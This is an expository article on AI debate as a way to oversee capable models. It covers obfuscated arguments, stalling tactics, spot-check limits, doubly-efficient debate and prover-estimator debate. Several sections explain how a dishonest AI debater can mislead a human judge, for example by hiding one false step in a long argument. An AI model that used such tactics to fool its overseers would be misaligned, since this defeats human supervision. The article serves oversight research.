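Ordinary lies are easier still to deal with. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a simplified game called feature debate. The world is a list of numbers called features, the answer to the question depends on some of them, and each argument reveals the value of one. Debaters never misstate a value, which Kovařík and Carey justify by pointing out that lying is a bad move if the opponent can identify the lie and the judge can test and penalise it. This reasoning is sound for lies the opponent can identify, but it doesn't apply to the false leaf in an obfuscated argument, which the opponent can't pick out from the true ones. Their basic model rules out that situation by letting both debaters see the whole world, although they mention debaters with imperfect information as a possible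 extension.

A debater can also make claims faster than anyone can answer them, a tactic often called a Gish gallop. This works in a spoken debate because refuting a claim takes longer than making it, and the audience may count unanswered claims as points won. Recursive debate removes most of the advantage. If the answer is supposed to follow from all the claims together, the critic only has to refute one, and a debater who makes a hundred careless claims will include many that are easy to refute. An obfuscated argument may contain just as many claims, but nearly all of them are true.

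Kovařík and Carey model stalling arguments, which also work because time is short. They consider questions where a misleading point looks plausible and takes a long time to answer. In their example, an unlikely problem would reduce the correct answer from 1 to 0, but an equally unlikely fix cancels it, and both are present. At first, the judge takes neither into account. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's estimate drops to 0, and the honest debater has to use its next turn to reveal the fix. The dishonest debater can repeat this with other problems, or pick one that takes several turns to explain away. The judge will hear only a fixed number of arguments, so the false answer wins if the debate ends after a problem is revealed but before it is explained away.

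An argument's length alone can have the same effect. Kovařík and Carey describe a question whose answer is "yes" only if every feature on a long list has the value 1. When they all do, the honest debater has to reveal every feature to prove the answer, while the dishonest debater only has to avoid revealing any.

In both cases, the honest debater knows what to say and only needs enough turns to say it. Kovařík and Carey prove that feature debate favours the true answer if each debater makes one argument per round and the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, because either debater can then reveal everything that matters. More rounds would help much less against an obfuscated argument. If the debaters in the ten-level logic example could go back and examine 100 different leaves, the critic would still miss the false one about 90% of the time.

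## Why a judge cannot tell such an argument from a sound one

Suppose the outcome of a debate depends on a long argument, and the critic insists that the argument contains a mistake but can't say where. The critic may be honest and attacking an obfuscated argument, or dishonest and attacking a sound one. Barnes and Christiano find that the two cases look almost the same to the judge.

| | Honest critic, obfuscated argument | Dishonest critic, sound argument |
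|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | False | True |
| What the argument's defender says | A flaw is so unlikely that the judge should trust the argument | The same |
| What the critic says | There is probably a flaw somewhere, but the critic can't locate it | The same |
| Any step the judge checks | Almost always correct | Always correct |

The judge can't see whether the conclusion is true, since that is what the debate is about. The only difference it can observe between an obfuscated argument and a sound one is that checks on the obfuscated argument very occasionally reveal a false step.

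The two cases can arise together, as in the debate about the factors of RSA-2048. The honest debater has to convince the judge that its primality test works, so it offers a proof in two parts, that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies any number the test calls composite is composite. The honest debater can say only that one of its opponent's two intervals must contain a factor. The dishonest debater can make the same kind of objection to the proof, that one of its two parts must be wrong.

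If the judge gave a critic credit for claiming that an argument has a flaw somewhere, without naming the step, a dishonest critic could defeat any long argument, because the claim takes no effort to make and no single check can refute it. Debate would then lose completeness for every question whose answer needs a long argument. If the judge ignored such objections, obfuscated arguments would win and debate would lose soundness. Declaring a draw wouldn't help much either. Barnes told Filan that she worried as much about dishonest debaters forcing a draw as about them winning, because constant draws would make debate unusable.

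### What a judge learns from spot checks

The judge could disregard what both sides say and check some steps at random. Take an argument with 1,000 steps, all of which have to be correct, and suppose that it either is sound or has exactly one false step. If there is a false step, a judge who checks 50 steps has a 5% chance of finding it. If the judge initially thought the two possibilities equally likely and all 50 steps are correct, the probability that the argument is sound becomes

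$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.513.$$

Fifty clean checks have raised the judge's confidence from 50% to about 51%. Many more checks are needed to make a real difference.

| Steps checked | Chance of finding a single false step | Probability that the argument is sound if every check is clean |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 51% |
| 250 | 25% | 57% |
| 500 | 50% | 67% |
| 900 | 90% | 91% |
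| 990 | 99% | 99% |

Barnes and Christiano point out that a complicated debate would be unnecessary with enough resources to check that many steps. Both debaters could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through every step.

Checking adds little even when the judge starts with greater trust. If 90% of the arguments that reach the judge are sound, 50 checks that find no error raise its confidence in an argument only to about 90.5%. The share of sound arguments would probably fall during training, because a debater that hid one error in each argument would go undetected 95% of the time.

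Choosing cleverly which steps to check doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues prove a limit that holds even if an honest critic helps the judge. They can see the entire argument tree, use the result of each check to choose the next, and question the other debater as much as they like. If the argument needs all $n$ of its claims to be true and the judge and critic can make $m$ checks, there is always a flawed version that they accept almost as often as the sound one, with a difference in probability of at most $m/n$.

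If a judge can check only $m$ of an argument's $n$ claims, there is at least one claim that it checks with probability at most $m/n$. If only that claim is false, the judge reaches the same verdict as it would for the sound argument unless it checks that claim. With 1,000 claims and 50 checks, the judge's chances of accepting the two arguments therefore differ by at most five percentage points. To judge each argument correctly at least 90% of the time, it would need at least 800 checks.

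This result assumes that the only way to learn whether a person would accept a claim is to ask about that claim. An expert who can sense which claims are weak has information that the assumption rules out, so they may do better.

The figures so far also assume that the judge never misjudges a step it checks. If it wrongly rejected 1% of true steps and checked 50 of 1,000 steps, it would report at least one error in 39.5% of sound arguments and 42.5% of arguments with one flaw. Most of the errors it reported would be false alarms.

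The physics debates required a very reliable judge. Alongside their obfuscated trees, Barnes and Christiano published parts of two honest ones. In the honest tree for "Switch", the question about the streetcar, the largest disagreement at any leaf was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest debater at a leaf, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

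The threshold is so high because of the logarithmic scoring rule. Suppose the honest debater gives a true claim a probability of 99.9% and the dishonest one gives it 96%. The honest debater gains $\ln(0.999/0.96) \approx 0.04$ if the judge finds the claim true, but loses $\ln(0.04/0.001) \approx 3.7$ if the judge finds it false. The honest debater scores higher on average than the dishonest one only if the judge is at least 98.9% sure that the claim is true.

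A dishonest critic can therefore greatly reduce a judge's confidence in an argument by raising a small doubt about each claim. If an argument needs 30 claims, and the judge gives each an independent 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only $0.96^{30} \approx 0.29$.

### Possible signs of an obfuscated argument

Random checks would matter less if obfuscated arguments had a recognisable feature. Barnes suggested to Filan that the rules could forbid certain styles of argument and that monitors could watch for anything suspicious. This would work only if honest arguments did not share the forbidden feature.

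Barnes and Christiano argue that honest debaters often have to give arguments that don't match their own reasoning, so a judge can't reliably spot a bad argument by looking for such a mismatch. A physicist can explain in two sentences why the streetcar keeps its speed, but only to someone who shares the physicist's concepts. For a layperson, the physicist has to justify every shortcut or do without it. The honest tree for this question already had around 30 nodes with less than half of it filled in.

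Obfuscated arguments are also long and conjunctive, so one wrong step can make the whole argument fail. Honest arguments can be like this too. The honest tree for the iceberg question had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. Barnes and Christiano thought that the honest debater would probably lose if the judge assessed one particular node. The debater would have to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and the buoyancy from both water and air. To a judge, this may look like a dishonest debater changing its story.

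A more promising sign is that the subclaims are much harder to settle than the original question, as in the factoring example. Barnes told Filan that the proof of the primality test is fairly short, so it should be much easier to find a mistake in the proof than to find the factors. If nobody can find a mistake, there probably isn't one. Failing to find a factor in some interval is much weaker evidence that the interval contains none. A judge who understands this can tell the two arguments apart, but this sign is harder to use on the physics trees, because they consist of ordinary claims about mechanics and a layperson has little idea which of them an expert would struggle to check.

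More generally, a judge might reason that a capable critic would have found a flaw by now if there were one. The value of this reasoning depends on the critic. If it would find a real flaw 90% of the time, its failure to find one raises an even prior to 91%, but if it would succeed only 5% of the time, the figure is 51%. The judge therefore has to know how likely the critic was to succeed. According to Barnes and Christiano, an honest debater defending a sound argument may be unable to establish this, for any of these reasons:

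- It isn't true that the critic would have found a flaw.
- It is true, but the honest debater doesn't know that.
- The honest debater knows it from experience but can't convey its reasons to the judge.

They also note that people have believed some incorrect proofs for years. In a well-known case, the mathematicians Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem around 1990. In 1998, Carlos Simpson claimed to have found a counterexample, but he couldn't show where their proof went wrong. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. The Nautilus article *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* describes how Voevodsky spent years checking the details and remained convinced that the result was right. In autumn 2013, he confirmed that the main theorem was "plainly wrong".

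Simpson was in much the same position as an honest critic of an obfuscated argument, although nobody had tried to hide the error. His counterexample was better than a bare claim that something must be wrong, because others could examine it. Even so, one of the theorem's authors took 15 years to accept that it was false. We can't tell from a single case how often this happens, but it does show that a judge can't treat several years of expert scrutiny as proof.

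Nobody seems to have tested directly whether judges can tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes debates between people who wrote freely, quoted evidence and interacted with the judge, and obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in them. That result is only mildly reassuring, for the same reason as with other debates that rely on quotations. The paper suggests watching for obfuscated arguments in future debates on harder questions.

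### Expert instincts that don't break down into steps

One commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether its opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but added that an obfuscated argument only has to avoid looking suspicious to the judge. The honest debater may find the argument very suspicious and still lose the new debate because it can't explain why.

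A physicist might say that, after solving many problems, they have a feeling that one approach will be messy and another will be clean. This feeling may be a good reason to distrust an argument, but it comes from experience, not from inferences a judge could check. Barnes and Christiano's working hypothesis is that there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step or by learning from data and generalising. Debate is designed to check step-by-step reasoning. They argue that in many situations an expert is entitled to be 90% confident in an answer but couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument that justifies this confidence in steps a layperson can verify.

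An AI debater could try to turn its experience into such an argument. Barnes told Filan that, in principle, the debater could claim that a rule of thumb worked well on the first half of its training data and also on the second half. Its opponent could challenge either claim, and they could keep splitting the data until they reached examples that the judge can check.

In practice, an efficient model won't store a record of how well each of its rules worked on each part of the data. If the claim is false, the opponent can't identify which half to challenge, just as it can't identify which interval contains a factor of RSA-2048. Trying to explain why an argument looks suspicious therefore runs into the same problem the explanation was meant to solve.

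### Learning the prior

Christiano proposed making this kind of knowledge available to the judge through a method he called learning the prior, which Barnes calls imitative generalisation. The method goes through the data once and produces something that people can understand and consult whenever a debate depends on experience.

Barnes illustrated it with dog breeds. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photos is standing on snow, but in the photos that still need labels, some huskies are on grass. A model trained in the usual way may learn to recognise the snow instead of the dog. Learning the prior would work as follows, using people who know what dogs are but don't know the breeds:

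1. An algorithm searches through possible written guides to identifying breeds.
2. People use a guide to label the photos whose labels are already known, which shows how well it fits the data.
3. People also judge how plausible the guide is in itself. It is plausible that huskies are big, fluffy dogs that look like wolves. It is much less plausible that a husky is any dog in a snowy picture, although both descriptions fit the labelled photos.
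4. The algorithm chooses the guide with the best combined score.
5. People use this guide to label the new photos, and a model learns to imitate them.

If $z$ is a guide, $x_i$ is a photo and $y_i$ is its known label, the algorithm looks for the guide that maximises

$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z),$$

where $P_H$ is the probability that a person would assign. The method gets its name from $P_H(z)$, the prior, which is how probable the guide seems before anyone compares it with the data. A person wouldn't have to make every judgement, since models could learn to imitate people's answers.

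In a physics debate, the guide would include what the model had learned about when arguments from energy are more reliable than arguments from forces. An honest debater could then cite the guide instead of arguing about all the training data. The guide would probably be too long for a person to read, so Barnes imagined using debate to assess it.

Barnes told Filan that she and Christiano didn't have a version that seemed likely to work. Text is a poor way to represent some kinds of knowledge. Trying to write down everything learned by AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes, would involve a hopelessly inefficient search, and people wouldn't understand the result. The guide "copy the output of this big neural network" also fits the data very well but is useless. People would have to give it a low prior, but it is unclear how to ensure that a more informative guide is chosen.

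One option is to use a neural network with notes explaining what each part detects. If the notes on the husky detector showed that it relied on snow and ignored ears and fur, people could reject it as implausible. Barnes thought making this work would be close to solving the hard problems of interpretability, the study of what neural networks have learned and how they use it.

No one appears to have published a working version of learning the prior that can settle debates of this kind. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, written in 2022 for a research training programme, observes that Christiano described the idea at a very high level and left a great deal to work out. Its author found the idea instructive to study but did not regard it as a complete plan for alignment. Irving, who had written a follow-up called "Learning the smooth prior", suggested in a comment on the notes that people might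 be able to restrict a model to acting on knowledge they can interpret if "something like ELK works". ELK (eliciting latent knowledge) is a line of research on getting models to reveal what they know.

### Arguments a judge can still trust

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge who cannot recognise obfuscated arguments can trust an argument only if a critic choosing branches at random could find any flaw in it. Some arguments meet this condition because they are small relative to the computation available during training, though they can still be far too large for an unaided person to understand.

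A commenter suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in language the judge understands. Each could then quote passages from the other's text and demand support for them. Barnes replied that this would work and was close to how she imagined people would run debate in practice. But it only works for questions whose full argument is short enough to write down.

Other arguments meet the condition because they are robust, meaning that they fail only if many steps are wrong. Suppose an argument with 1,000 steps fails only if at least 100 of them are false. If it does fail, 50 random checks have a better than 99% chance of finding a false step. The chance is about 40% if ten false steps are enough to make the argument fail, and 5% if one is enough.

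The same is true of the claim that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when a majority needs only 50. If fewer than 50 do, a judge who can assess individual papers has about a 96% chance of finding a false subclaim by checking ten of the 66 at random. Li and colleagues argue that people should be very suspicious of arguments that depend on imprecise human judgements at every step and are highly sensitive to individual pieces of evidence. Prover-estimator debate formalizes this idea as a requirement called stability. The method can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that it will reject both.

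Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough. They think that researchers who want to supervise AI systems making such decisions must either identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws, or find a way to trust what models have learned from data without verifying it through debate each time.

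## What is lost when debaters have limited computing power

The theorems about PSPACE and NEXP show that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but they don't limit how much computing power the strategy requires. For many questions, it requires more than any real system has.

The standard proof that debate can solve any problem in PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Suppose a computation runs for $2^{100}$ steps but uses little memory, and Alice claims that it ends in "yes". She states what the memory contains halfway through, Bob says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this on the half he chose. After 100 rounds they reach a single step, which the judge checks after reading only about 100 snapshots of the memory. But to choose the right half in the first round, Bob has to know whether Alice's halfway snapshot is correct. Unless there is a shortcut, he must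 run $2^{99}$ steps to find out, which would take about 20,000 years on a machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second.

For NEXP, the debaters need even more computing power. The computation's memory may be too large for the judge to read, so Alice can describe each snapshot of it only loosely. Barnes and colleagues point out that her description of the midpoint might fit an exponential number of exact states. Some could follow from the starting state and others could lead to the final one, even if none does both. Bob therefore can't learn which half to dispute by asking a manageable number of ordinary questions. With cross-examination, he can ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate about single bits of any snapshot. He can also predict the copy's answers and treat them as Alice's complete record of the computation. He finds an incorrect step in the record and leads the debate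 there. If Alice then changes one of the bits, he shows the judge what her earlier copy answered. But the record has exponentially many entries, so only a debater with unlimited computing power could search it.

Barnes and Christiano expected debaters to have limited computing power, but hoped that a trained model would represent some problems compactly enough to solve them quickly, even if a solution in human terms would be exponentially long. Debate would then let the model explain only the parts of the solution that the judge needed to see. By December 2020 they considered this too optimistic. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can trust little beyond what that debater can verify. In terms of complexity classes, if debaters are limited to P, people can trust only conclusions in MA.

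MA, like NP, needs only one AI system, which gives the judge a proof to check, but in MA the judge may also make random choices. If Barnes and Christiano are right, adding a second debater doesn't extend the range of questions the judge can decide when both debaters are limited to polynomial time. They present this as an analogy, not a theorem. Barnes had originally hoped that a debate could run in polynomial time even over an argument tree of exponential size.

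### Writing out the whole argument

An opponent can still save the judge a great deal of work. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) set out to show how much in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, first released in 2023. They had in mind tasks such as drafting a law or a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions but having experts read every draft is too expensive. They wanted debate to be "doubly efficient", meaning efficient for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater should be able to win without doing much more computation than the task itself requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements should stay fixed however long the task is.

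Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras treat a task as a program written in ordinary language, such as instructions for reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search for studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results with a particular statistical model. Most of these steps are mechanical, but whether a study has a "clear" flaw is a matter of judgement. They model human judgement as an oracle that answers such questions in one step. The debaters have learned enough about people to predict the oracle's answers, so only the judge's questions go to actual people.

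The debate has three steps.

1. Alice writes out the entire execution of the program, line by line, including her prediction of every human judgement.
2. Bob names one line that he says is wrong, and the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The judge reads those lines and checks that one step, asking a person at most one question. If the step is correct, Alice wins. Otherwise Bob wins.

If the program takes $T$ steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to $T \log T$. The $\log T$ factor comes from tracking a position among $T$ lines and is small, since $\log_2 T$ is only about 20 for a million steps. The judge's reading time grows only with the length of a single question and with $\log T$, and a person still answers at most one question.

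This removes obfuscation because Alice has to commit to every step before Bob chooses one. Bob runs the same program and compares his transcript with hers, so he finds any mistake without guessing. Extra computing power doesn't help Alice lie, because the program determines what each line should contain. In the debate about RSA-2048, she would have to write out either around $10^{308}$ claims about possible factors, which is impossible, or a primality test, whose few thousand multiplications Bob can repeat.

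Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a recursive version. Instead of writing everything out, Alice states the contents of the memory at the halfway point and Bob picks a half, as in the proof for PSPACE. With a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds. Recursion causes no trouble here because Bob can run the whole computation himself, so he always knows which half is wrong.

In another version, Alice must find the solution as well as defend it. For example, the researcher might ask only whether caffeine improves learning. Alice then writes a plan, justifies each part and carries it out, and Bob can dispute any line. This extends the method to problems in NP and, under a condition on how sensitive the program is to people's answers, in MA. It therefore covers the class that Barnes and Christiano thought limited debaters could not go beyond, while the judge checks only one step of the proof.

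The condition is needed because people disagree. To allow for disagreement, Alice states a probability for each answer, such as a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a particular study. The two debaters then settle the answer for that step by drawing a random number that neither controls. Bob can stop the debate whenever he thinks a probability is wrong, and the judge then polls people about that one question. If the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4, Alice wins.

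Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long program. The theorem therefore requires a bound $K$ on the program's sensitivity. If $O$ stands for people's true answers, $O'$ for slightly different ones, and $M$ for the program, then

$$\bigl|P[M^{O}(x)=1]-P[M^{O'}(x)=1]\bigr| < K \cdot \max_z \bigl|P[O(z)=1]-P[O'(z)=1]\bigr|.$$

The chance of a final "yes" changes by less than $K$ times the largest change in any single answer. The average of 1,000 people's answers easily meets such a bound, but whether an odd number of them said "yes" does not, because changing one answer reverses the result.

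The number of human judgements now grows with $K^2$. A program with $T$ steps can have a $K$ as large as $T$, so the judge saves effort only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. With the constants in the published proof, settling one disputed step would take about 20 million human judgements even when $K$ is 1. The theorem is a result about growth rates, and a practical version would need a much smaller constant.

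Complexity theorists already know how a weak checker can verify a single powerful system's work without a second debater, in one case by reading three randomly chosen bits of a specially encoded solution. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note that these methods require a mathematically exact definition of the task. The main theorems behind them are false when the computation can query an arbitrary black box, and human judgement is available only as a black box.

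One exception is robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives a method for checking these with one AI system and no opponent. The system first commits to its full list of questions and answers by publishing a short cryptographic fingerprint of it, so it can't change an answer later. It then proves that the list leads to the claimed result and reveals about $1/\varepsilon$ randomly chosen entries for checking. A false result would need many wrong answers, so the checks are likely to find one. The guarantee covers only systems limited to polynomial time, since one with unlimited computing power might break the cryptography.

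Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that both methods still require an AI system that can produce a complete argument which people could check, given enough time. They leave open whether an honest debater could always have an efficient strategy when no such argument is short enough to write.

### How little the judge has to read

The idea of writing out a computation and pointing to one step also gives a much stronger result about the judge's effort. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of the question and the transcript a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. They prove that for a question of $n$ bits, reading a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ is enough for exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which include all of PSPACE. The "/poly" means that the judge may also use a reference text of polynomial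 length, the same one for all questions of a given length.

The proof starts from an ordinary 2018-style debate, in which the judge performs a polynomial-time computation on the transcript to decide who won. Alice now also writes out the result of every elementary operation in that computation, and Bob names one that she got wrong. The judge reads which operation Bob named, its two inputs and its output. For a computation with $m$ operations, this is about $\log_2 m + 3$ bits, or 23 bits for a million operations.

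Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a question of a million bits needs only around 20 such readings, however hard the problem is. That figure assumes the judge's computation is about as long as the question. If the computation takes $n^2$ operations for a question of $n$ bits, the same formula gives 43. Both numbers are tiny, and they can't fall much further, because a judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can take account of at most $2^\ell$ different bits. When the answer depends on all million bits, the judge therefore has to read at least 20. Choosing bits at random could reduce this minimum by about three if the judge may be wrong up to a third of the time.

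All of this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The new part of the debate, in which Alice writes out the judge's computation, would be easy for real systems. But it is added to a PSPACE debate that may take them exponential time to play well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list one open problem as whether so few readings would still be enough if the debaters had limited computing power.

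| Result | Computing power of the honest debater | Questions covered | Judge's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Unlimited | PSPACE | Polynomial time |
| Debate with cross-examination (2020) | Unlimited | NEXP | Polynomial time |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2024) | About $T \log T$ for an argument of $T$ steps | Those with an argument that people could check in full | A fixed number of human judgements, if $K$ is fixed |
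| Debate query complexity (2026) | Unlimited | PSPACE/poly | About $\log n$ bits |

The 2026 result is encouraging about how much human time debate requires, but obfuscated arguments are a problem because of the debaters' limited computing power, not limited human time. In the debate about RSA-2048, the judge has to do only one division, but the honest debater loses because it can't work out which one.

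### When the full argument is too long

Doubly-efficient debate would be enough if AI systems could always write out their reasoning in steps that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the 2024 post by Jonah Brown-Cohen, considers the case where they can't. A version of the reasoning that people can follow may exist but be enormously long. Human judgement and AI reasoning are both computations, and according to a widely held thesis, any computation can imitate another with only a polynomial slowdown. But if that slowdown were $t^{100}$, ten steps of AI reasoning would become $10^{100}$ steps of human reasoning. For example, a model might have condensed patterns from its whole training dataset into a quick rule of thumb, and justifying the rule to a person could mean going back through the dataset.

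The post describes this situation with two oracles, each of which can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". $H$ is human judgement, as before, and $D$ is what the AI debaters can work out quickly with everything they have learned. $D$ can answer every question that $H$ can, and some that $H$ can't. People don't have to take $D$'s answers on trust, because a debater can expand each one into a longer series of steps that $H$ can check.

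Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 10,000 steps, each step uses one answer from $D$, and each answer expands into 10,000 steps that a human can check. In doubly-efficient debate, Alice would have to write out all $10{,}000 \times 10{,}000 = 100$ million human-checkable steps. A debate with two levels would take much less computation.

1. Alice writes out the 10,000 steps of AI reasoning.
2. Bob names one that he says is wrong.
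3. Alice expands that step into 10,000 human-checkable steps.
4. Bob names one of these, and the judge checks it.

Alice writes about 20,000 steps, 5,000 times fewer than before. The reduction grows quickly with more levels of AI judgement, each expanding into the level below. With three levels, she writes 30,000 steps instead of a trillion.

This works as long as $D$ knows the answer at every step. Bob can then compare each of Alice's 10,000 answers with his own and dispute one that differs. But suppose that $D$ would say "I don't know" to all 10,000 questions. Alice still answers "yes" or "no" each time, and exactly one of her answers is wrong. Bob may know from some other method that her conclusion is false, but he has no answers of his own to check hers against. If he picks a step at random, he has a 1-in-10,000 chance of finding the error. To be sure of finding it, he may have to expand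 every step, which takes up to 100 million steps and is the work that the recursion was supposed to avoid.

Alice can do this with little computation, as in the factoring example. Doubly-efficient debate is safe from this trick because every line of the transcript is either a mechanical step or a human judgement that both debaters can predict. If Alice may rely on questions that neither debater can answer, Bob can again only guess.

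The same fault appears in iterated amplification, another method for supervising capable AI systems, which Barnes told Filan is closely related to debate. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into subquestions for copies of the current model to answer. The combined answer is used to train a better model, and the process repeats. Amplification has no opponent, but it depends just as heavily on good decompositions. In a reply to a reader, Barnes described the equivalent of an obfuscated argument as a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. If someone split the RSA-2048 question into intervals and the model answered "no factor here" every time, nearly all of its answers would be right, but the combined answer would be wrong and the next model would be trained on it.

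Barnes added that we can't always tell such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it. She planned a longer post about this, but a reader who later looked for it couldn't find it. The case that amplification has this problem is therefore plausible but much less developed than the case that debate does. She and Christiano call the problem a possible "quantitative limitation" of both methods, which seems right because either method can still handle trees small enough to check in full.

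### Testing a debater with planted questions

When Alice answers questions that $D$ can't, she claims to know something she doesn't. The 2024 post proposes that Bob attack this claim by making up a question similar to the ones she says she can answer, constructed so that he secretly knows the answer. Computer scientists call this kind of secret a trapdoor.

1. Alice writes out her steps as before.
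2. Bob may dispute one of them in the usual way. Or he may put a planted question to a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate.
3. If the copy fails to answer it, Bob can make the planted question the topic of the next round.
4. If the copy answers it, Bob has to go back and dispute one of Alice's original steps.

Factoring suits this method well because multiplying is easy and factoring is hard. Bob picks two large primes, multiplies them and gives the product to the copy. He then asks whether there is a factor in an interval that contains one of his primes. If the copy answers no, Bob knows the answer is false and can lead the debate down to the prime he chose. The judge confirms it with one division. If the copy could reliably give the right answer, Alice would have been telling the truth about her abilities. But then Bob, as a copy of the same model, could also have found the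 false step in her original argument.

The method works only if Bob can produce such questions with their answers and Alice can't tell them from the real ones. If Bob chose his primes in an unusual way, the copy might recognise the test and truthfully say it doesn't know, while Alice went on bluffing about RSA-2048.

The post gives a case in which Bob can't produce a planted question. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a string that looks random. Nobody knows a much better way to get a particular kind of output than trying inputs one by one. In a proof-of-work puzzle, like those in Bitcoin mining, the solver is given one string and must find a second so that the hash of the two together meets a fixed target. If the hash had to start with 80 zero bits, a solver would need around $2^{80}$, or $10^{24}$, attempts. Alice can claim, for one range of strings after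 another, that the range contains no solution. To plant a puzzle with a known solution, Bob would have to solve one himself.

Giving each puzzle its own target makes planting easy, because Bob can choose a solution at random, hash it and announce the result as the target. Without the solution, the copy can't feasibly tell that target from a random one. The post suggests that planting depends on having some freedom to choose the output. Bob has the same freedom when he hides a group of mutually connected points in a random network, since he can choose the group first and then add the connections.

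Restricting debates to questions with this freedom is hard. One idea in the post is to require that whenever a test for solutions comes up in debates, the opposite test comes up about equally often. Bob could then write down any problem and any candidate solution, check which of the two tests the candidate passes, and ask about that one. But reversing a test can turn an easy problem into an intractable one. It is easy to decide whether a network has a route between two points that is at most a certain length. Deciding whether it has a route longer than that which visits no point twice is NP-hard, so debaters who had to answer both versions would need abilities that no efficient system is likely to have.

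A commenter raised the more basic objection that the fresh copy can answer "I don't know" when Bob presents a new number. The copy would notice that it doesn't have the factors, which might distinguish this case from one in which Alice does have them. For instance, an honest Alice might know the factors of the number in the original question because she made it herself, yet be unable to factor any other number. If the judge counted "I don't know" against her, she could lose while telling the truth, but if the judge ignored it, a dishonest Alice could escape every test by giving that answer.

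One of the researchers acknowledged the problem. To make the test fair, they would need to show that the planted question and the original one are related in difficulty, so that repeatedly failing to answer the first is evidence of not knowing the second. They didn't know how to state that assumption in a plausible and useful way. The researcher added that they had since found a protocol with better properties, prover-estimator debate, which keeps the recursion but has the critic assign probabilities to the subclaims instead of naming the false one.

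## Prover-estimator debate: asking the critic for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, takes the critic's place, but he only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice must then pick a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

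If neither debater can find the flaw, Alice is now at a disadvantage. In the debate about RSA-2048, Bob can run a primality test and say that the claim of no factors is almost certainly false. When Alice splits the range into two intervals, he can say that each has a 50% chance of containing the factor. Alice can gain from his estimates only if she knows more than he does about where the factor is.

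*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a pull request that puts all its logic into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure it contains bugs without being able to point to one, and the author probably doesn't know where they are either. In ordinary recursive debate, this reviewer would lose. As an estimator, the reviewer can give low probabilities to the author's claims that the parts work, and the author must then show that one of those probabilities is unreasonable. The author's best defence is to supply enough tests that, taken together, they make it likely that the code works, even if no single test is convincing.

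### The rules

The July 2026 version of the protocol, described here, corrects an error in the original. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule $M$ for working out whether a claim is true from the answers to its subclaims. For example, a claim might count as true only if all its subclaims are true, or it might be enough for most of them to be true. The debate has $d$ rounds, numbered down from $d$ to 1, followed by a final check by a person, which counts as round 0.

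Alice first says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives his probability that it is. The software draws "true" or "false" at random using Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small initial reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round then has six steps.

1. Alice bets that Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
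3. Bob gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The software draws one of these combinations at random, using Bob's probabilities, and applies $M$ to it.
5. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she bet on, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
6. She chooses a subclaim as the next topic, and Bob's probability for it carries over to the next round.

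With four subclaims, Bob gives 16 probabilities in step 3, one for each combination of true and false subclaims. A separate probability for each subclaim would not let him say that exactly one of the four is false when he has no idea which.

Alice's reward in round $k$ is

$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, a_k\, \bigl(M(z_k) - \hat p_k\bigr),$$

where

- $\rho^{-k}$ is the stake for the round, which depends on the stability number $\rho$;
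- $a_k$ is Alice's bet: 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right";
- $z_k$ is the combination of true and false subclaims that the software drew;
- $M(z_k)$ is 1 if the current claim would be true given that combination, and 0 if it would be false;
- $\hat p_k$ is the probability that Bob gave the current claim before Alice split it up.

The initial reward is $\rho^{-(d+1)}$. Bob's total payoff is Alice's with the sign reversed.

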